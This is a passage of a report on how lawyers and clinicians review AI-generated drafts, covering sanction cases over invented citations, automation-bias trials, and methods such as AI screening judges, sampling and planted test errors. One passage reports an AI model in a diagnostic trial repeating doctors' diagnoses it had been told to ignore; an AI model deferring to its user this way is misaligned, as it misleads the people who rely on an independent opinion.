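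The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, whereas doctors in the dermatology and pathology trials caught a third or fewer. They also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. The students may have done well partly because each decision was yes or no, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation had the right answer. It may also have helped that they could open the quoted passage and compare it with the requirement, which is much quicker than searching 55 pages.

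The assistant helped less where the answer depended on more than one passage. To prove that it owns a debt, a company has to document every sale since the original lender gave up on collecting it. Students caught three of the six breaks in this chain of sales, with or without the assistant. Students using the assistant also sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right.

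No such test has included the court. Its attorneys have far more practice than the students but less than half the time, at four minutes per case. They might gain more from the assistant, or they might stop opening the quotations. The design suggests that a service for tenants could make review more reliable by showing the lawyer the exact line of the petition behind each statement in the draft. That would help the lawyer catch a misread date, but not a defence that neither the petition nor the draft mentions.

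### What surveys of lawyers cannot show

A survey can measure how many lawyers use AI, how many have had training and how many work under a written policy, but none of these figures shows how often reviewers catch errors. The firm in *Withers* had a written policy, and its lawyer still filed invented material.

People may also be honestly mistaken about their own work. Before the Stanford pilot, clinicians tended to agree that the drafts would save them time, and afterwards they tended to agree that the drafts had, but the logs showed no saving. Their average score for the mental burden of the work fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. Garcia and colleagues had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. The relief could still be real, because correcting a draft can feel easier than starting from nothing,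 even if it takes as long. Similarly, a lawyer who says that AI makes work easier may be right without knowing whether the work is faster or more accurate.

Questions about diligence are harder to interpret because respondents know the proper answer. Even so, only 66% of general practitioners in a survey cited by O'Kane and colleagues said they had read the terms and conditions of AI note-taking tools. A legal service's terms may include the requirement that a lawyer review each answer.

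A service could learn more from its own records than from asking its lawyers whether they check carefully. Time stamps, like those used in San Diego, would show how long each draft was open, and saved versions would show what the lawyer changed. A lawyer who approves a draft after 20 seconds is unlikely to have checked its citations. If the draft was open for 12 minutes, the lawyer may have read it carefully or may have taken a phone call. The service would have to check the answer a second time to find out whether an error got through.

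## Court and regulatory records of failed review

Courts sometimes carry out this second check. A judge who cannot find a case a lawyer cited may order everyone who signed the document to explain how they prepared it. Their answers reveal who wrote the draft, who read it and what they looked up. The studies of clinics and debt courts mostly lacked these details. But judges ask only after they find an error, so these records are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails.

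### A verification policy in Mississippi

On 8 June 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued a sanctions order in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* after both sides cited invented cases in a dispute over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state, who wrote the briefs, and a local lawyer, whom the court's rules hold responsible for the conduct of the case. Each brief carried the names of both of that side's lawyers.

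The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm, which had started using an AI research tool only 90 days before the court raised the problem. The firm's standard procedure required its lawyers to verify the tool's output independently. The partner did not, and cited four cases that do not exist. Judge Sharion Aycock also found that the partner knew the supplier had not designed the tool to cover Mississippi law. The city's local lawyer had not read earlier documents before letting the partner add his signature to them, and he did not see these briefs before the partner filed them.

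On the other side, Kathleen Wilson, a sole practitioner with no AI policy, used a program called First Drafts to write a brief that cited two invented cases. Wilson's local colleague discussed the substance of the drafts with her but did not look up the cases. None of the four lawyers discovered the problem until Aycock could not find the cases.

Aycock removed all four from the case and barred the two lead lawyers from the court for two years. The partner had to pay $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each. Only Wilson had to take a course on AI, because the partner had already attended courses that covered it. The partner filed the briefs unchecked despite having both training and a policy, the safeguards that legal institutions most often prescribe.

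A similar policy had already failed in an Alabama federal case, *Johnson v. Dunn*. According to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*, the law firm Butler Snow had required written approval and independent verification for generative AI since June 2023. But one of its partners added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. The Daily Journal reports that a second partner then read one of the motions but did not check the citations either. At both firms, the policy relied on the lawyer who had used the AI to check its output, and nobody confirmed that the lawyer had done so.

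### Six hours of work on a specialist tool's draft

A search of a legal database would have exposed the invented cases in Mississippi within minutes. The errors in *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) were harder to find because the cited cases were real. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a clean 40-year disciplinary record, was challenging a sentence increase that John Farris received for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that owns the legal database Westlaw. Howe worked on the resulting draft for six hours. He filed it on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris*.

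The brief contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources it cited. It also misreported the outcome of an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, in which the Sixth Circuit had upheld a similar sentence increase, not reversed it. Howe prepared a reply brief in the same way, and it repeated two of the false quotations. Software that checked only whether each case existed would not have flagged either brief.

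The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found the false quotations while reading the briefs and, in February 2026, ordered Howe to explain them. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal and replaced him, and Farris's new lawyer had to start the briefs again.

Six hours is 30 times the 12 minutes assumed earlier for an answer to a tenant. Howe said he spent the time supplementing the draft, so he may have spent most of it adding arguments. A law firm that recorded only how long the file was open would have had good reason to think he had reviewed it thoroughly.

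### Invented cases in a judge's order

American trial judges sometimes ask one side's lawyers to draft an order for the judge to sign. If the judge does not check the draft, a lawyer's invented cases can become part of the court's decision. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals vacated an order denying a request to reopen a divorce because the order relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

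The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond to the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One invented case supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeal judges suspected AI use but had no proof. They fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed.

About ten weeks after that decision, another Georgia judge signed an order with the same defect in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence, had asked for a new trial. According to *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft a brief opposing the request and a proposed order, and verified none of the citations it generated. The order the judge signed contained nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point.

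Payne's lawyer had not noticed the false citations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). The state's Chief Justice raised them at a hearing in March 2026, six months after the trial judge had signed the order. The prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge had all missed them. Each had a duty or a strong reason to check the citations, but each could have assumed that somebody else had.

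The Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. It also told the trial judge to write a new order without help from either side. Payne's lawyer complained that this remedy for the state's mistake would keep his client in prison for months or years longer while she waited for a decision.

### Three solicitors at Pinsent Masons

The most detailed record comes from Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm. In March 2026 it asked the High Court in London to transfer several insolvency cases from a practitioner who was changing firms. The proposed order would also have released that practitioner from liability. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), the judge says he asked the firm what power the court had to grant this release in a liquidation.

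A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program that the firm was testing. The program produced a false version of rule 12.37(5) that expressly gave the court this power. The real rule is about who may apply for a transfer. The answer also included a recommendation to check the wording on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A sent the invented text to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power and found none, but thought that Lawyer A had found it.

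Lawyer A then used the program to draft a letter to the court. The firm's records show what happened on 30 March:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | Lawyer A sent the draft to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, the partner in charge |
| 1.10 pm | Cottee replied that it looked "good to go", without checking the rule |
| 2.10 pm | Poulton approved it after a cursory review, because Cottee had already seen it |
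| 2.27 to 2.42 pm | Lawyer A asked the program for the exact wording again, and its replies repeatedly advised checking the official text |
| 2.51 pm | Lawyer A sent the letter to the court, with the quotation marks around the invented rule removed |

Cottee and Poulton, both senior lawyers, approved the letter without independently checking the rule. Cottee took Lawyer A's quotation at face value, and Poulton relied partly on Cottee's approval. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI, so they never saw the program's warnings. The firm's policy required staff to fact-check all AI output and a qualified person to check client work, but it could not show supervisors AI use that nobody had mentioned.

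Mullen knew this part of the insolvency rules and was surprised to learn of a power he had never noticed. He looked up the rule and searched for the quoted phrases, then asked the firm where they came from. Nobody else was likely to catch the mistake, because the application was uncontested.

Lawyer A used the program again to prepare the reply. When Lawyer A pasted in the real rule, the program's output stated that the quoted words did not exist and recommended admitting this frankly. Lawyer A instead asked it for an explanation of why the firm had cited the rule. Poulton, who believed that Lawyer A had done real research, suggested describing the text as a summary. The firm's second letter described it that way, and Mullen found the explanation impossible to accept.

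Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Mullen accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead the court. He left the regulator to investigate Lawyer A's honesty because Lawyer A had given no evidence.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are most likely to invent authority on unsettled questions, where little real authority exists. It also warns that a run of correct text can make a lawyer trust the invention that follows. Mullen's question fits the first claim, because lawyers disagreed about whether the power existed. But the argument is based on a greatly simplified mathematical model, so it cannot show how often real systems fail in this way.

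### What the counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although the list includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. It covers false arguments as well as false citations. Some entries involve no professional review because the parties represented themselves.

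The list contained 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it had grown to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Williams gives the highest figure, more than 2,293.

The SRA's count for July 2025 to July 2026 is much smaller, at 42 reports. These are not findings of misconduct, and the Law Gazette notes that several investigations are continuing. The reports also include confidentiality concerns, such as solicitors entering client information into ChatGPT, that are unrelated to whether anyone checked the output.

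Neither figure gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers have prepared with AI or how many errors they removed before filing. The same count could result whether lawyers catch most errors or none. For example, if AI puts invented cases into 100,000 drafts, lawyers catch 90% of those drafts, and courts identify a fifth of the 10,000 bad filings that remain, the list gains 2,000 entries. It would gain the same number if only 4,000 drafts contained invented cases, lawyers caught none, and courts identified half.

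A rising count could mean that lawyers are checking less, that more of them are using AI, or that judges have become better at spotting invented cases. Naito points out that institutions can respond only to the errors they detect, so missed errors do not lead them to improve their checks.

The records also contain mainly errors that are easy to prove. A judge can use a legal database to confirm that a cited case does not exist. Showing that a lawyer misstated a real case takes longer, as in *Farris*. If a brief leaves out a controlling decision, the other side may cite it and win, but the judge would usually have no reason to ask whether AI had prepared the brief. Omissions in private advice are even less likely to be discovered. If an online service fails to tell a tenant about the deadline and the tenant loses by default, the tenant may never learn that the advice was incomplete, and the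 court never sees the advice.

### Whether sanctions improve checking

Lawyers in these cases found errors quickly once a court ordered them to look. After Aycock's order, Wilson's local colleague checked every citation in their side's filings and found further misstatements of law and a false quotation. Leslie identified 12 bad citations beyond the nine that the Georgia Supreme Court had listed. Most of these lawyers had not looked up the authorities at all, whereas doctors in the medical trials often considered wrong AI advice and still accepted it. The threat of punishment is more likely to make lawyers check their citations than to stop doctors from accepting wrong advice they have already considered.

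There is little direct evidence on deterrence, and it is discouraging. Wilson apologised to Aycock at a hearing on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March, Wilson filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. Aycock had not yet imposed any penalty in *Withers*, so this shows only that one lawyer did not change after a public hearing and the threat of sanctions. Lawyers who began checking their citations after reading about *Withers* would not appear in any record.

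The growth of Charlotin's list does not prove that sanctions have failed either. The sample of federal complaints described earlier suggests that the use of AI in court papers has also risen sharply, so cases could have multiplied even if each lawyer had become more careful. A better test would compare random samples of filings from before and after a court began imposing heavy penalties, alongside samples from a similar court that did not.

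A fine alone may be too small to make checking worthwhile. Suppose looking up every citation in a brief takes half an hour, which costs $150 at $300 an hour. A lawyer who cared only about a $3,500 fine would save money by skipping the check unless the chance of being fined exceeded about 4% per brief. The other consequences are usually more serious. Howe lost his pay for an entire appeal, and the lead lawyers in *Withers* lost the case and two years of access to the court.

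Lawyers cannot easily predict these consequences. Kegler Brown, a law firm, compares *Farris* with a decision that another federal appeals court issued four days earlier, and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach. Steptoe reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026. Restrepo and colleagues note that judges have declined to impose sanctions where they found no bad faith.

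Courts can also require better checking directly. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $3,000 and ordered her to certify, on every later filing in the case, that she had independently verified all the citations. A false certificate would be easy to expose if a cited case did not exist, so this order may work well for invented citations. Like New York's model rule, however, it does not address omissions.

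Severe penalties may also discourage lawyers from admitting mistakes. Mullen wrote that if Pinsent Masons had explained the first letter truthfully and apologised, he might have taken no action beyond making sure the firm paid its clients' costs. Treating prompt admissions more leniently gives lawyers a reason to correct errors they discover after filing.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Naito's summary, this person takes responsibility without meaningful control. The arrangement protects the system, and the organisations that built or deployed it, at the expense of the nearest human.

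Most of the lawyers in these cases do not fit that description well. Lawyer A could have opened the legislation website in a few minutes, and the program had suggested doing so. The local lawyers in Mississippi could have refused to let anyone use their signatures on documents they had not read. Howe chose to use CoCounsel, and he could have looked up three quotations in six hours.

A lawyer who reviews answers for the tenant's online service would fit it much better. The company decides how many answers the lawyer must approve each day and what appears on the screen. If the AI treats a holdover case as a claim for unpaid rent and the lawyer misses the error at the end of a long queue, the lawyer may face a complaint or a lawsuit. Yet the lawyer may have had no power to slow the queue or question the tenant, and the AI supplier's terms may make the reviewer responsible for accuracy.

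Some judges have looked beyond the person who made the mistake. An English judge declined to refer a solicitor to the SRA over two invented cases, calling the problem "in substance a failure of management" at the solicitor's firm, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. In another English case, a consultant solicitor relied on documents prepared with a paralegal's help, and the firm's director approved the email filing them. The judge referred both the consultant and the director to the regulator, the Law Gazette reports.

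A majority of the Georgia Supreme Court admonished the district attorney's office as well as Leslie, because Leslie had filed the documents on its behalf. Two justices disagreed. They accepted that the district attorney was ultimately responsible for her staff, but thought she had to be able to trust them and had already responded firmly.

These decisions move some of the blame to managers but not to the companies that supply the AI. Restrepo and colleagues say that courts have no settled approach to product liability for legal research tools, so the consequences fall mainly on lawyers. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must understand the risks of AI even when it comes from a trusted legal supplier. That rule protects courts, but suppliers would have more reason to prevent false quotations if they shared the consequences.

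### Why personal liability can make a signature valuable

The reply to Elish's concern is that a signature is useful because the person who signs has something to lose. English judges usually decide applications like the one from Pinsent Masons without a hearing, which they can do only if they can trust what solicitors tell them. After the firm's letters damaged that trust, Mullen no longer felt able to rely on its other documents. He called a hearing and initially ordered one of the applicants, who had done nothing wrong, to attend and confirm his own witness statement.

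If solicitors could avoid responsibility by blaming an AI program, judges would have to check every quotation themselves. Clients would also have less reason to pay for a lawyer's approval. A tenant cannot judge whether a legal answer is correct, but may reasonably trust it more if a lawyer has risked a licence on it.

This argument is strongest where the signer could have prevented the mistake. It justifies holding lawyers strictly to account for citations, which they can look up before signing, but not placing all the blame on a reviewer who had too little time or information to find an omission. The threat of punishment cannot make that reviewer's signature more reliable unless the reviewer can refuse to sign. In such cases, the company that sets the workload should share the liability.

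## Attempts to make review more reliable or less costly

A company that shared liability for missed errors would have more reason to change how its reviewers work. Researchers, regulators and other industries have tried several changes. Some should help a reviewer catch more errors, while others save the reviewer's time for the outputs that most need it.

### An AI interview with the advice held back

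A doctor or lawyer who reviews a finished answer cannot see what the AI failed to ask. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and history by text chat without giving a diagnosis or treatment plan. A second AI program checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. g-AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either releases the message or arranges a follow-up.

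Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and went through each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the documents without knowing who had produced them, and independent physicians graded the results.

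| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different doctors and cases. The saving is also much smaller than the one assumed earlier for the tenant's service, where a lawyer spends 12 minutes reviewing an answer that would take an hour to write. With a 40% saving, that review would take 36 minutes.

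The review was the weak part. The doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 cases and better in only four. Some of this may be regression towards the mean, since the diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. But the independent physicians considered the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43%, the doctor had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

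The doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, perhaps because they could compare the note with the transcript. They complained that they could not easily contact the patient themselves. Nobody had trained them for the task, and Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, expect that training would improve the results.

The interview may help a tenant more than the approval step does. A system that asked every tenant about the lease, any subsidy and how the papers arrived would give the lawyer facts that a one-line question leaves out. It would still miss some, as g-AMIE did not cover more than a third of the warning signs. A legal version would also have to avoid giving advice, and people disagree about what counts as advice. Three raters labelled 1,309 turns of earlier medical dialogues for individual advice, with 80% agreement.

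Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a related system with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, so a doctor watched every chat live. The doctors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, once because the AI had described a past operation as a future one.

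The clinicians who later saw these patients received the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they reported that they had no chance to read either before the appointment. g-AMIE avoids part of this problem because nothing goes out until a doctor acts, but a doctor in a hurry could still release the message without reading the transcript.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

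Reviewers who form their own view first should be harder to mislead. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 American doctors. The trial used the same written cases as the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped.

In the second-opinion group, doctors diagnosed each case using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answer into a customised version of GPT-4. The model produced its own analysis and a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could then revise their answers. In the first-opinion group, doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering.

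Doctors scored 75% on average before they saw any AI output, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between using the AI first and using it second could be due to chance, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. However, the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points.

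This does not show that deciding first is a poor safeguard, because the AI was usually right in these cases and doctors who relied on it more would be expected to score higher. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report a catch rate. In the second-opinion group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. So doctors can still make wrong changes after committing to an answer, as some of the dermatology physicians described earlier did.

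In the trial, the AI also tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses after seeing them, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Similarly, a lawyer who typed "nonpayment case, ten days to answer" and then asked for a second opinion might get an answer that repeats any mistake in that summary. A service can prevent this by generating the draft first and hiding it until the lawyer has written down their own assessment.

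Deciding first added only about a minute per case (11.5 minutes instead of 10.5), but both groups had to write out a diagnosis and its supporting evidence anyway. A lawyer who would otherwise just approve a draft would lose more time. In a quicker version, the lawyer would read only the tenant's message and note the type of case, the deadline and the likely defences before opening the draft. This would take perhaps two minutes and is aimed at omissions, although Everett and colleagues did not test anything so brief.

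### Withholding advice that may be wrong

An AI system can also withhold doubtful advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all three or none, and each condition called for a different treatment.

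The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. Half of those six cases included at least one prediction that was probably wrong. About half of the clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The results for the doubtful predictions were:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
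|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the advice restored diagnostic accuracy almost to its level without AI, and clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments. But they still missed 42% of the needed treatments, significantly more than when they worked alone. They also missed more diagnoses, though that increase could be due to chance.

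Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the tool's deferral on a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had been required to confirm that a deferral did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only two points among those who had, so familiarity may help. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, which could explain the difference.

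The equivalent in a legal draft would be an answer that covers the deadline and the broken heating but leaves the housing subsidy for the lawyer to consider. The lawyer might see a nearly complete answer and move on. Withholding doubtful content could therefore replace incorrect statements with omissions, which are harder to find.

Identifying which predictions to withhold would also be harder in real use. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to pick out the wrong predictions, so their results show how clinicians respond to near-perfect selection. A real service would have to rely on a signal such as the AI's own confidence, which was high for most of the wrong answers in the Indian contract law test.

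### Software that checks citations

Software can look up a citation in a legal database and report whether the case exists. It can also search the judgment for any words the draft quotes, which would probably have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*. Neither check requires a lawyer's judgement, and both cost little once a service has access to the full text.

Checking whether a case supports a claim is harder. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real citations and tested whether 14 configurations of language models noticed. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations that pointed to the wrong case. When the case was right but the citation pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong passages in opinions. Larger models and longer reasoning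 only narrowed the gap, though newer models may do better.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), the citation benchmark described earlier, showed that false alarms add to the work of review. GPT-5 also needed an average of 15 steps to check each excerpt from a legal brief. Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases, who include most tenants, are at a disadvantage.

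A draft can pass all these checks and still be bad advice. Rafael Patron, writing in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), describes a trainee's research note on time limits that cites six real cases correctly. The supervising partner checks the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs the note, but it could have misread the facts, applied the wrong test or missed a point that would have changed the advice. Patron adds that a junior's own draft usually shows where its author was unsure, through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, whereas an AI draft reads as finished throughout.

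### A second AI that screens the answers

A second AI can judge whole answers, and a professional can then review only those it flags. The best test with real users was at the Mayo Clinic, where 112 patients asked an AI assistant about preparing for and recovering from surgery. For *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had physicians classify all 1,285 exchanges and then gave the same exchanges to a separate AI judge.

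The physicians considered 357 of the assistant's responses wrong. The judge flagged 322 of these (90%) and missed 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 correct responses (5%).

In the earlier example with 50 wrong drafts in 1,000, full review cost $60,000 and left about 30 wrong answers. A screen as good as the Mayo judge would flag about 45 of the wrong drafts and 51 of the correct ones. If the lawyer reviewed only those 96 and still caught 60% of the errors, about 24 wrong answers would remain, at a cost of about $5,800. Fewer wrong answers would remain than under full review because the lawyer would not see most of the correct drafts and so could not introduce errors into them. On the same assumptions, the screen would have to flag about 70% of the wrong drafts to leave as few wrong answers as full review.

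A service for tenants might not reach 70%. The Mayo judge could consult approved guidance on the subjects patients asked about, and an eviction service would need to build similar guidance and keep it up to date. The 357 wrong responses also included cases where the assistant had failed to find an answer, which are easier to spot than fluent bad advice. A screen may also miss most omissions, as the AI judges of clinical notes did in the tests by Fox and colleagues.

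The assistant and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots. Different models might share fewer. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had AI systems in different medical roles discuss difficult cases and write a joint opinion. The joint opinions scored higher than the lead role's first opinion on all five criteria used for both, though the scoring was done by an AI judge calibrated against physicians. Bokov and colleagues caution that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. They also cite a comparison in which such systems processed more than ten times as much text as a single model for only moderate gains in accuracy.

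### Sampling and risk tiers

A service can also review a random share of its answers and use the results to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Garfield.Law's founder planned to move to sampling of this kind. If a share *p* of all answers contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains none is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If reviewers find no serious errors in a random sample of *n* answers, a service can set a 95% confidence limit on the true error rate by finding the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If lawyers check 300 random answers and find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. If they find one, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

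At $60 each, 300 reviews cost $18,000, while reviewing all 100,000 answers in a month would cost $6 million. But a serious error rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 1,000 serious errors a month, and every one outside the sample would reach a client. To lower the upper limit on the serious error rate to 0.1%, lawyers would have to check 3,000 answers and find no serious errors.

A sample with no errors can also miss a problem with one kind of case. If only 10 of the 300 sampled answers concerned holdover evictions, a quarter of all holdover answers could still be wrong even if reviewers found no errors in those 10. The estimate also no longer applies once the service changes its model or the law changes.

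The rule of three assumes that reviewers find every serious error in the sample. If lawyers catch only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 answers puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 1.7%, not 1%. Sampling does leave money for a more thorough check. A service could pay lawyers $90,000 to spend an hour researching each of the 300 questions from scratch, which is a small fraction of the cost of full review.

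Utah is moving from full review of AI-issued prescription renewals to sampling. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes three phases for a company called Doctronic. Physicians first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally check random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the first phase covers 250 renewals and that the company will check 10% of cases in the second.

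The state has set numerical targets for another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly random sampling begins. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, which would fall short of Legion's first target.

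Physicians' agreement with an AI is an imperfect test of its safety. If careful physicians would disagree with an AI 3% of the time, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first stage by luck. Any AI would pass if the physicians approved everything without reading it. A regulator that uses agreement to decide when review can end therefore needs to know how many errors the reviewers catch.

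The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic agreement, arguing that every refill requires a fresh assessment of side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A renewal can match the patient's record and still be wrong because nobody asked about a new symptom.

Risk tiers address part of that objection by giving dangerous cases more attention. Doctronic may renew prescriptions for only 191 common drugs, excluding narcotics and stimulants. Legion's system must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Patron recommends that law firms sort AI-assisted work by the consequences of an error. A partner would check a covering letter against the file, but would test the reasoning in a note that the client will use to decide whether to sue.

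Suppose a fifth of tenants' questions involve a court date or a threatened lockout, and these account for 80% of the serious errors. Lawyers who reviewed only those questions and caught 60% of the serious errors in them would remove 48% of all serious errors. Full review at the same catch rate would remove 60% but cost five times as much. However, reviewing only the riskier questions requires sorting them first. If an AI misclassified a court case as a general question about repairs, that mistake would both make its answer dangerous and keep the answer from being reviewed.

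AI companies' rules may also prohibit reviewing only some answers. OpenAI's requirement of "appropriate involvement" might allow sampling, but Anthropic's terms would not allow it for advice on an individual's eviction, because a qualified person must review such advice before it reaches the tenant. For the same reason, Anthropic's terms would not allow a second AI to let unflagged answers through without human review.

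### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Airports routinely test whether their baggage screeners are paying attention. Software adds a picture of a weapon or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe how the screener then receives a message saying that the item was artificial or that they missed it. The United Kingdom regulates the use of these images for cabin baggage. QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the programme for more than 20 years.

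Records of how many planted items screeners detect can show when their performance slips. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport checkpoints in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer planted items after ten minutes. The detection rate fell by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. Airports in the European Union limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

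A legal service could do much the same by adding questions from fictional tenants to the review queue, with drafts that contain known errors. Because the tenants are fictional, no real client could receive a flawed answer. The service could alter a deadline, cite a real case for something it did not decide, or delete a defence from a complete answer. Deleting a defence would test whether lawyers notice omissions, which citation software cannot detect. Adding fictional questions with correct drafts would show how often lawyers make wrong changes.

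A small test measures a reviewer's catch rate only roughly. If a lawyer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the lawyer might miss most errors or catch four in five. With 120 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. At $60 a review, testing with 200 planted errors would cost $12,000. A service could afford that to test its reviewers as a group, but perhaps not to test each lawyer.

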